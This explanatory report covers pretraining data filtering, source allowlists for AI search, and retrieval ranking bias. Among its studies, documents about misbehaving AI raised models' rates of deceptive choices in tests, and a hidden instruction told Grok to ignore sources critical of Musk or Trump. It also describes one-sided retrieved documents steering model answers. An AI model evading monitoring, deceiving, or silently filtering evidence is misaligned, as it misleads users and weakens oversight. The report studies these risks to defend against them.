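### Less favourable reports from AI companies

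OpenAI got weaker results from filtering with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction in biology text. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

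This result provides little evidence about the effect of removing a subject altogether. After a dataset is halved, a fact that appeared in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty. The comparison also involves two different models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data.

Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons, and Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained why in a post on X. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results, and Wei thought that making models truly unhelpful for weapons work would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers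 that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers.

Wei gave no scores, model sizes or details of the filters, so outsiders can't check how hard Anthropic tried. Still, Wei's account fits the published numbers fairly well. The narrow filter that Chen and colleagues tested lowered scores by only 2.9 points. O'Brien and colleagues brought scores close to chance by deleting about a twelfth of all pretraining documents, and their models were weak to begin with. It is also easier to make a model fail an exam than to make it useless to someone who can give it documents and a search tool.

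The main disagreement is about whether a more capable model could work out the missing facts from the biology it still knows. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues, which is encouraging. But their largest models had 1.8 billion and 3 billion parameters, respectively, and neither experiment tested whether a model could reason through many steps from general knowledge to a specific method.

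For hacking skills, there is evidence from a much larger model. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks it used later in training, while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

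| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. However, they undid only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The cuts therefore did not remove the model's ability to hack.

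Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the cuts mattered, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test and the released version did not.

Hacking may be unusually hard to remove because it draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can understand a large program and find its bugs has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Moonshot wanted to keep those programming abilities, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

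### Whether a model must know a harm to recognise it

A model that has never read hate speech might fail to recognize it. This worry began with filters for toxic text, meaning insults, threats and slurs. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently selected data for *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Filtering out toxic text made the models less likely to produce it but also lowered their scores on standard tests. Rathi and Radford note in their summary of this work that models trained on the filtered data were also worse at identifying toxic text.

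In 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues and, separately, Kenneth Li and colleagues filtered toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. Some kinds of manipulative prompt worked better on these models than on models that had the same safety training but were pretrained with the harmful text included. Both teams suggested that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

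O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring precise knowledge, but not tendencies such as toxicity. A model can insult someone using common words that appear throughout its training text, so removing the most toxic pages does not remove the ability. A laboratory procedure depends on exact facts that appear in relatively few documents, and a model that never learned them can't reveal them, even if it complies with a request. This difference would explain why filtering worked for weapons-related biology and not for toxicity.

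Rathi and Radford tested recognition directly in their medical experiment. They first checked whether a simple classifier could tell medical tokens from others using the models' internal activity. It did only slightly worse on the filtered models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They then trained the largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, and tested them on new examples of both.

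How developers remove text affects a model's refusals, as does how much they remove. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. Loss masking gave slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering. Document filtering did worst, because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

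Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token removal to the simplicity of the task. The model only has to detect that a question contains words it has rarely or never learned about. A model can't detect toxicity this way, because insults consist mostly of familiar words. As this explanation predicts, they also found that the filtered models' internal activity was much less useful for distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, two subjects the filter had removed together. A model trained without any virology might similarly identify a virology question but be unable to distinguish a vaccine developer's question from a poisoner's.

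Because of that distinction, some researchers prefer to label hazardous text and keep it. *Mark, Don't Erase* put a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during an extra round of pretraining. The model learned both the facts and that they belonged to a marked category, which later helped it refuse hazardous questions. It refused harmless questions on related topics much less often than it did after ordinary refusal training. The researchers also varied how much hazardous knowledge the model retained, and its refusals became more selective as it retained more.

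Marking leaves the knowledge in the weights. Chen and colleagues raised this objection to marking methods in general, since a user who gets past the refusals may be able to extract that knowledge. Marking therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own computers and can monitor its use. The case for deletion is stronger when anyone can download the weights.

### Text about AI systems

Training data also contains many texts about AI, including novels about murderous robots, research on how models might deceive their developers and news reports of AI systems misbehaving. A model might learn from these texts how to evade monitoring, or learn that this is how AI systems behave. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. Wei doubted the value of filtering out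 material about weapons, but allowed that it might be worthwhile to remove papers on controlling AI systems, since most users would lose little.

In 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave, then measured how often the models chose a harmful or deceptive action in test scenarios. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI raised this rate, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it from 45% to 9%. Further training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these differences but did not eliminate them.

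The 45% figure comes from small research models in invented scenarios, so it does not estimate how often commercial systems misbehave. The large drop came from adding good examples, so it does not show that deleting bad ones would work equally well. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction. A tendency to deceive is more like toxicity than like a laboratory procedure, because a model can lie without having read any research on deception.

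Deleting the research could also make a model worse at two jobs that these scenarios would not test: monitoring other models for signs of deception and helping with safety research. AI companies use models for both, so a developer could need one model that has read this material to supervise another that has not.

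## Restricting an AI system to approved sources

Most organisations that deploy an AI system can't change what it learned in pretraining, but they can choose which websites it searches. An allowlist does this without a classifier. Someone judges each source once, when writing the list, and any mistake then affects every question the system answers.

### Setting the list

A programmer who connects an OpenAI model to the web can include a filter in each search request. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, the filter can list up to 100 domains to allow or up to 100 to block, and each entry also covers the domain's subdomains. In the documentation's example, a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, the filter limits the search to the sites of two medical databases, two US health agencies and the World Health Organization.

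The rules for Claude in Anthropic's *Server tools* are similar, except that a search entry can name part of a site, such as example.com/blog. The separate tool that opens a page at a given address matches only whole domains.

An allowlist doesn't guarantee that an answer came from an approved source. By default, both companies let the model decide whether to search, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that Claude answers questions about established facts without searching. If Claude does search and no approved page matches, the tool returns an empty list with no error message. Programmers using OpenAI's tool can require a search and request every address the model consulted, which also lets them check that the filter works. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that blocked domains still got through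 in 13 of 213 cases.

A reliability score instead places sources on a scale. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, gives each one up to 100 points for practices such as correcting errors and disclosing who owns it. A search service could use the score as a soft filter by moving low-rated sites down the results, or by showing the score to the model so that it can give the page less weight. If the service admits only sites with at least 60 points, the rating becomes an allowlist, and sites with 59 points and 5 points are both excluded.

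A score of 95 describes an outlet's general habits, not the percentage of its claims that are true, so a careful newspaper can still publish a false story, and a badly rated blog can reproduce a genuine document.

### A test with neurology guidelines

Masanneck (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, measured how much an allowlist improves medical answers. The test used 130 questions from an earlier study, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (2025), which drew on 13 guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology (AAN). Half the questions asked for facts, and half described a patient and required the model to apply several recommendations.

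On March 18, 2025, the researchers asked three models from the answer engine Perplexity every question. Each model answered four times using the open web and four times using only aan.com and neurology.org, the site of the Academy's journals. For comparison, the researchers asked OpenEvidence, a commercial system for health professionals that searches only biomedical literature. This produced 3,640 answers. Two neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled disagreements.

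| System | Correct, open web | Correct, allowlist | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% | 8 points |
| OpenEvidence | – | 82% (its own index) | – |

Sonar, the weakest system, gained the most from the allowlist. It ran on the same language model as Sonar-Pro but could take in less search material. With the allowlist, it performed nearly as well as Sonar-Pro did on the open web.

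The allowlist did less to prevent serious errors. Sonar's share of wrong answers fell from 12% to roughly 8%, so most of its 18-point gain came from answers that had been incomplete or slightly off. In the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

Weak sources also seemed to matter less to stronger models. When Sonar cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site, its odds of a higher rating were half as large. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro showed no significant effect. A better model may be able to discount a poor page. But the sources weren't assigned at random, so Sonar may instead have cited blogs on the questions that were hardest for it. All these models are now old, and the experiment can't show how much a current one would gain.

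### When the examiner wrote the approved pages

The Academy's guidelines determined the correct answers, and the allowlist sent the models to the Academy's own sites. The score therefore partly measures agreement with the approved source. If a guideline recommends drug A but a later trial in another journal shows that drug B works better, a model that reads only the guideline will answer A and be marked correct, while one that finds the trial may answer B and be marked wrong.

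Masanneck acknowledges that this overlap may have contributed to the gains but offers three counterarguments. The researchers had partly paraphrased the guidelines, so a model couldn't simply match their wording. The scores were also well below 100%. Finally, OpenEvidence, which probably includes the Academy's publications among many others, performed similarly. This suggests that authoritative sources in general matter more than these particular sites.

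The paraphrasing makes it harder to pass the test by copying, but the recommendations still come from the same body. The missing 11% is weak evidence too, because a system can make mistakes even with the right documents. In the earlier study, a GPT-4o system with only the relevant guidelines scored one or two points below the best results here, so 89% may be close to the highest score such models could get with the right documents.

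The comparison with OpenEvidence is ambiguous. Its 82% score is statistically indistinguishable from the better allowlist results, but also close to the two stronger models' scores on the open web. If authoritative literature were the main cause of the gain, one might expect a system that reads nothing else to clearly beat those open-web scores. But OpenEvidence may run on a weaker language model, and its maker publishes no technical details.

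Masanneck proposes a better test, which keeps the American questions but allows only European neurology guidelines. If Sonar still gained 12 points, for example, most of its 18-point improvement would not depend on access to the pages used to write the questions. A smaller gain would be harder to interpret, because European neurologists might cover fewer of the topics or reasonably disagree with the Americans. Researchers could narrow down the cause by also writing questions from the European guidelines and testing both allowlists on both sets. They could add questions about trials that appeared after the guidelines to check whether either allowlist blocks newer evidence.

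A hospital that wants its staff to follow the Academy's guidelines can still use the original result, because the allowlist clearly increased agreement with those guidelines.

### Iceland's archive and the open web

The neurology list suited its questions unusually well. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) studied approved sources that covered their subject much less completely in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent service of the University of Iceland, answers questions about the European Union. Before Iceland's referendum of August 29, 2026, on resuming talks to join the EU, the researchers compared two ways for an AI system to answer the public's questions.

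One version used about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and the other searched the open web. Both ran on Google's Gemini models and answered the same 287 questions, which an AI model had written from material about the referendum debate. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs made 551 evaluations of 449 answers.

The students flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%) and in 16 of the 262 archive answers (6%). The comparison isn't fair, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag an archive article only as outdated. The 35% also reflects individual opinions, since two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers.

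The archive's main weakness was coverage. Web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations. Archive answers did so in only 48.5%, mostly because the model responded that the archive didn't contain enough information. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 89% from the archive and 85% from the web to be factually accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

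| Outcome per 100 evaluations | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question accurately | 43 | 78 |
| Addressed it with a factual error | 5 | 14 |
| Did not address it | 52 | 9 |

The web version gave about 35 more accurate answers and 8 more inaccurate ones. For an operator who considers non-answers neutral, the archive is therefore better only if one inaccurate answer does more harm than about four accurate answers do good. That might be true for drug doses, but it seems less likely for most questions about fisheries policy. The ratio would change if the service updated its archive, and it doesn't include the damage to a public body's reputation from citing a partisan blog.

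Web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to address the question, and their language was not significantly worse. Reviewers who checked only whether an answer read well would therefore miss many of the bad sources.

The researchers also tested a gentler restriction, in which the web version's instructions listed trusted domains for the model to prefer but no software enforced the list. Those domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. An operator who wants the system to read only certain sites should therefore use the search tool's filter, since a request in the prompt may have little effect.

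Small technical differences had large effects. In 287 answers, the original web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the later test of the trusted list, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model and questions were the same as before, but the researchers collected the citations a few days later and in a different format.

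### What an unrestricted search lets in

NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots with false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* attributes the rise largely to web access. Chatbots that had previously declined to answer were now drawing on unreliable sites, some of which propagandists had set up for this purpose. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% in January 2026, for 11 chatbots tested on 10 false claims. Both the claims and the chatbots had changed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that chatbots improved. Neither figure estimates how often chatbots are wrong about ordinary questions.

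NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells ratings and data about false claims to technology companies, including AI developers, and the page offering the January report invites readers to ask about working with the company. A high failure rate makes its product look more necessary. The rate may still be accurate, but this interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources.

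Before the 2026 US midterm elections, two news researchers complained in Politico magazine that leading chatbots cite partisan websites and present the material as neutral news, according to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a joint experiment with NewsGuard, in which chatbots failed less often than search engine results did. The harm from leaving a chatbot's search unrestricted therefore depends on what its users would otherwise read, which for many is search engine results.

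AI systems sometimes cite bad sources because no better ones exist. Einarsson and colleagues cite research that found chatbots repeat Russian propaganda mainly on obscure questions that reliable outlets have barely covered. An allowlist would remove the propaganda, but it wouldn't supply the missing coverage.

Local elections create a similar difficulty. Voting procedures differ between states and often between counties, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), an audit of six models by a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. An OpenAI allowlist of 100 domains has room for every state's election office, but the country has more than 3,000 counties. A blocklist of known propaganda sites would leave the county pages available, but also any propaganda site not yet on the list.

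### Outdated, dissenting and specialised sources

A domain list can't distinguish a current guideline from one its publisher has replaced if both are on the same site. The Icelandic archive shows that even careful experts' work can go out of date. An operator can add a date filter, but age alone is a poor test, because a ten-year-old guideline may still be the best advice on a rare disease where nobody has run a new trial.

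Minority views are harder to deal with, because nobody knows in advance which will prove correct. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. The Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many of them, and published their evidence in *The Lancet* in 1984. An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for such ulcers until 1994. An AI system restricted to official recommendations would have missed the right answer for a decade, while one that could also read major medical journals would have found it. But journals also publish many surprising claims that later prove wrong, so the second system would have picked up more false claims too.

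The neurologists' guidelines have critics too. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* argues that the Academy's criteria conflict with US law, which requires the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain. On this view, doctors who follow the guidelines may declare a patient dead while part of the brain still regulates hormones. The dispute is unresolved. A system that could read only the Academy's sites might never find the legal objection, and it would in effect be treating an authority on neurology as an authority on the law.

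Reliability can also vary within one website. Vísir, an Icelandic news site, received eight flags in the Evrópuvefur evaluation. Every flag for untrustworthiness concerned an opinion piece from a member of the public, which Vísir publishes separately from its own reporting. Blocking the site to exclude the opinion pieces would also exclude its news. Anthropic's search filter could separate the two if they had different address paths. Otherwise, the operator would need a content filter.

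An operator can avoid some of these problems by having the system search approved sources first, and the open web only if those sources have no answer. Einarsson and colleagues suggest a related approach, adding the service's own archive to the sources that the web version prefers. The system could then label each claim with its source, so that readers could discount the less reliable ones.

### Who chooses the sources

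Whoever maintains an allowlist decides which arguments the system can read. Evrópuvefur's list of trusted domains came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with help from AI. The researchers also used that project's material to generate the test questions, although the students judged the cited pages for themselves. This is a milder form of the circularity in the neurology test, because the same project influenced both the questions and what counted as a good source.

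An allowlist based on the students' flags could also have favoured one side of the referendum. Only two of the Icelandic news outlets that the web version cited had nationalist-leaning audiences, and the students flagged both. One of them, the broadcaster Útvarp Saga, openly opposes EU membership and received more flags than any other outlet. The students may well be right about the outlets' editorial standards. The researchers told reviewers to judge sources by reliability rather than political position, but acknowledged that the reviewers' own views could have influenced their judgments. Still, if both outlets were removed, the system would get the case against membership mostly secondhand, from other outlets' reporting.

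In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered that it had been instructed to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone, believing it would help. Babuschkin called the change inconsistent with xAI's values and said the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

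This instruction selected sources by their conclusions, so Grok was supposed to ignore even a well-researched page if it named either man. Grok may not have followed the instruction consistently, since the Icelandic experiment shows that a model can largely ignore a list of preferred sources in its prompt.

Users caught the instruction because Grok displayed its reasoning and would reveal its prompt. If the employee had blocked the same pages in the search software, users would have had no instruction to find. Babuschkin's explanation implies that one person could change, without anyone else's approval, which evidence a widely used chatbot was supposed to consider. A company could require a second person to approve such changes, and it could publish the list and its history so that outsiders could test whether the filter favours one side.

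## How ranking turns small preferences into one-sided evidence

The instruction to Grok specified which pages to ignore. A ranking system can skew the evidence without anyone choosing what to exclude, because it scores every page and the model reads only the few that score highest.

### Scores and cut-offs

A retriever can score pages by their words or by their meaning. BM25, a standard keyword formula, gives a page points for each word it shares with the question, with more points for rare words and an adjustment for the page's length. A neural retriever uses a language model to convert the question and each page into long lists of numbers, known as embeddings. It then compares the two lists, usually by their cosine similarity:

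score = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| × |**d**|)

Here **q** is the question's embedding and **d** is the page's. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A page's embedding doesn't depend on the question, so the search company can compute it in advance.

One kind of reranker, a cross-encoder, reads the question and a page together and gives the page a new score. In newer systems, a language model reads a batch of pages and lists them in order of relevance. A hundred pages may not fit in one prompt, so the model sorts perhaps ten at a time in overlapping batches, which lets a good page near the bottom move up the list.

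The answering model reads only the top *k* pages, so a page whose score is a thousandth of a point too low to be included has no effect on the answer.

Suppose 100 relevant documents bear on a question, fifty on each side. Their scores follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), except that one side gets a bonus of half a standard deviation, perhaps because its documents have a style that the reranker favours. The bonus is fairly small. A random document from the favoured side outscores a random one from the other side 64% of the time, compared with 50% without the bonus. The cut-off *t* for the top ten is roughly the score that ten documents exceed on average:

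50 × P(*Z* > *t* − 0.5) + 50 × P(*Z* > *t*) = 10

*Z* is a score drawn from the standard normal distribution. The solution is *t* ≈ 1.57, and 14.2% of the favoured documents score above it, compared with 5.8% of the others. The top ten therefore contains about seven documents from the favoured side and three from the other. The same calculation gives the split for other cut-offs.

| Documents read | Favoured side | Other side | Favoured share |
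|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 74% |
| 10 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 71% |
| 20 | 13.4 | 6.6 | 67% |
| 50 | 29.9 | 20.1 | 60% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The bonus matters most at the top of the ranking because a small shift in a bell curve changes its tail much more than its middle. For the same reason, a larger candidate pool makes the top results more one-sided. With 500 documents on each side, the top ten would split about eight to two.

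These are averages, and the effect on a single question can be larger. A system that reads five documents would read nothing from the other side about 22% of the time, compared with 3% without the bonus. Applying the preference twice also increases the effect. If the retriever passes on fifty documents with this bonus, and a reranker then gives the same side the same bonus on independent scores, the top ten will contain on average about 7.6 documents from the favored side and 2.4 from the other.

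### Documents that are easier to find

Neural retrievers learn from examples in which people have marked documents as relevant to particular questions. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) investigated whether these retrievers also learn that some kinds of document are usually relevant, whatever the question. They call this tendency a relevance prior.

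To plant a preference in small retrievers, researchers took 1,000 questions, each with a relevant document, and put the marker "[X]" at the start of most of the relevant documents and few of about 200,000 others. They trained the retrievers on this collection, then tested them on new questions where exactly half of the relevant documents had the marker. The retrievers had more trouble finding the relevant documents without it. BM25, which doesn't learn from relevance labels, showed no such effect.

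Valentini and colleagues looked for priors in real retrievers by training a simple classifier on the document embeddings of BGE, a high-performing retriever. The classifier never saw a question, but when given one document that people had judged relevant and one that nobody had judged, it picked the relevant one about 93% of the time on FEVER, a collection for checking claims against Wikipedia. On some scientific collections it did no better than chance.

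The way people build these collections probably explains much of the pattern. For one, annotators wrote questions after reading the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, so the relevant passages were mostly opening paragraphs. The retrievers favour this kind of broad, self-contained, explanatory text. Among answers from the question site Stack Exchange, conceptual explanations had high priors and step-by-step instructions had low ones.

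Longer documents tend to have higher priors and might be easier to find for other reasons. Valentini and colleagues therefore paired 1,000 high-prior Wikipedia paragraphs with low-prior ones that were similar in length, vocabulary and at least seven other features, and had a language model write questions for each. Three neural retrievers ranked the high-prior paragraphs substantially higher, while BM25 showed a much smaller gap. The researchers still describe the evidence from real retrievers as an association, and did not measure whether the priors change an AI system's answers.

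A prior for style tilts the evidence on a disputed question only if the two sides write differently. For the herbal supplement, it could lower the rank of a technical paper that found no effect, but it could also lower the rank of a badly formatted shop page. The three retrievers' priors were moderately correlated, so the same documents may be hard to find in several search products.

### Dates, positions and names

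Publication dates can affect a reranker even when they are false. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven language models rank 100 passages for each question. They then added invented dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank the passages again. One passage moved 95 places. In one of the two test collections, the top ten passages chosen by Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive model, became 4.8 years newer on average, and its top fifty became 1.3 years newer. The larger models were less sensitive, but the dates affected all of them.

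The design probably overstates the effect of the dates, because the oldest dates started at the top and any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. All seven models are also from 2024 or earlier.

A language model's ranking can also depend on the order in which it receives the documents. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) attributes a tendency to favour early passages partly to the models' design and partly to training examples in which relevant passages are unevenly spread across positions. The first retriever's ranking can therefore influence the result a second time. In tests on recommendation systems, Bito, Ren and He (2026) found in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* that giving every position equal exposure doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models could still rank the same items inconsistently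 when their input order changed.

Preferences for publishers' names are more closely linked to one-sided evidence, because many publishers have a known political leaning. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve language models from six developers. They wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attached different outlets' names, and asked the models which story met higher journalistic standards. They swapped the names and the order so that a model with no preference between outlets would choose each outlet about equally often. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same ones.

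Some of these preferences are sensible. When models chose papers for a university reading list, they picked those labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medicine but 19% of the time for computer vision. Others depend on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the source was identified by name but 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle.

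Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers sometimes hid the outlets' names and sometimes swapped them. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and their choices changed when the names were swapped. Articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

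Instructing the models not to be swayed by preconceptions about news sources made little difference, and sometimes it strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Instructions can change a model's choices in other tasks, however. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to choose an Amazon seller by price, it picked the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48%. It may be easier for a model to apply a criterion it is given than to stop applying an unstated one. Hiding the sources' names would be more reliable, but it would also discard useful information about their expertise.

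### How far a selected set moves an answer

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how a model's answers change with the balance of the arguments it reads. They collected human-written arguments on 107 American controversies and gave nine language models either no arguments, balanced sets, sets split three to one, or one-sided sets. The models' answers generally moved in proportion to each side's share of the arguments.

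Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues when it had no arguments to read. With three arguments for removal and one against, it supported removal 93% of the time. With one for and three against, it opposed removal 59% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B always criticised the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it. When it also read one argument in favour, it criticised the law only 7% of the time. Excluding the last remaining document on one side can therefore skew a model's answers much more than excluding one of several.

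A model is right to change its answer after reading relevant evidence, and it would gain nothing from retrieval if it never did. But it shouldn't treat a selected set of evidence as representative. If it reads seven good arguments for a policy and three against, it should take all ten into account, but it shouldn't conclude that 70% of the available arguments favour the policy.

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) separated the effect of which items a model reads from the effect of their order. An AI model wrote 100 posts about remote work, with the same range of strength and tone on each side. Another model read 50 of them and recommended a company policy, which Usman scored as 0 for full-time office work, 1 for a hybrid arrangement and 2 for mostly remote work. In each of three conditions, ten of the 50 posts were neutral. The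 other forty all favoured the office, all favoured remote work, or were split evenly between the two.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, recommended remote work in all 50 trials after reading the balanced selection and in all 50 after reading the remote-leaning one. After reading the office-leaning selection, it switched to hybrid work in 34 of 50 trials, which lowered its average score by 0.68. Reordering the same 50 posts changed the average by only 0.06, which could be chance. Order can still matter earlier, because a position-sensitive reranker may change which pages the answering model reads. The selection did not change the recommendation from Google's Gemma 4, which was hybrid work in every trial.

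### A short test for susceptibility

Long tests of every model on every decision would be expensive, so Usman tried a shorter one, the counterfactual evidence audit. A model makes the same decision in two separate runs, once after reading five posts for the office and once after reading five matching posts for remote work. Usman used the difference between the two decisions to predict the difference that 45 other posts would make, 35 favouring one side and ten neutral.

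Usman checked the forecasts on three models that were not used to develop the test, with six workplace decisions each. Across these 18 cases, the rank correlation between the short and long results was 0.855, where 1 would mean identical order. The forecasts missed by 0.17 points on average, compared with 0.44 for a forecast of no effect. With a threshold of 0.2 points, the audit flagged nine cases, all correctly. It missed four of the thirteen cases with an effect of that size, so a model that passes may still be susceptible.

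These results came from models that read and reacted to a few posts at a time. When the models received all 45 posts as one file of retrieved documents, as they might in an AI search system, the link with the five-post test was not quite statistically significant.

Usman also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 inside Codex, the company's coding agent. None of the 18 effects of reading 45 posts was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The two largest were shifts of 0.40 points, so the result doesn't prove that these agents are immune. Reading only five posts moved GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.65 to 0.75 points on every decision, while reading 45 moved it by 0.05 to 0.40. The ten neutral posts in the longer set may have weakened the effect, or the one-sidedness may have been easier to notice in a longer set, but Usman tested neither explanation. The difference matters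 because AI search services often cite only a handful of pages.

All of these experiments used synthetic posts on a single topic, and nobody checked independently that the arguments on the two sides were equally good. The models also had to choose one of three options, so they could not express doubt or say that the evidence looked one-sided.

### Warnings compared with better selection

Usman's experiments with retrieved documents included a warning that an untrusted ranking system had chosen them and might have deliberately overrepresented one viewpoint. Across seven models, the warning reduced the effect by an average of only 0.025 points, which could be due to chance. It noticeably helped one model and made little difference to the others.

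A larger test on a recent commercial model had a similar result. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) put 210 questions on 42 controversial topics to Claude Opus 4.8. They added one-sided documents to the collection it searched. Two people checked a sample of 252 of these documents and judged that the sources supported the claims in all of them, so there would have been no reason for a fact-checking filter to remove them. The retriever ranked documents by cosine similarity, and the model read the top five. Each answer scored +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

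At the highest dose, the added documents made up an average of 19% of the argument documents on each topic but filled 28% to 35% of the five places. Being written by AI models may have helped them, since Valentini and colleagues cite earlier research showing that neural retrievers score AI-written passages above human-written ones. The average answer was +0.04 without any added documents. Supporting documents moved it to +0.37, and opposing ones moved it to −0.33.

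The effect on Opus 4.8 was much clearer than the effect of 45 posts on GPT-5.6. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues gave the model just five retrieved documents and told it to base its answers only on them. Usman's agents read many more documents and had no such instruction.

Yang and colleagues then compared two remedies. In the first, they told the model that the documents might be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on both sides. In the second, a small classifier sorted the retrieved documents by position so that the model could read two in favour, two against and one neutral, if the search had found enough of each.

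| Added documents | No remedy | Instruction only | Balanced selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14% of the topic's documents | +0.30 | +0.17 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Supporting, 19% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Opposing, 14% | −0.23 | −0.22 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Opposing, 19% | −0.33 | −0.29 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

An instruction can't supply the documents that a search left out or indicate how many there were. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate what a search missed, but a model needs more than a general warning to use them. Balancing suits questions where neutrality is a reasonable target, but if nine-tenths of good studies agree, a quota of two for and two against recreates the false balance that Cao and Sun described.

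### When the documents change but the verdicts do not

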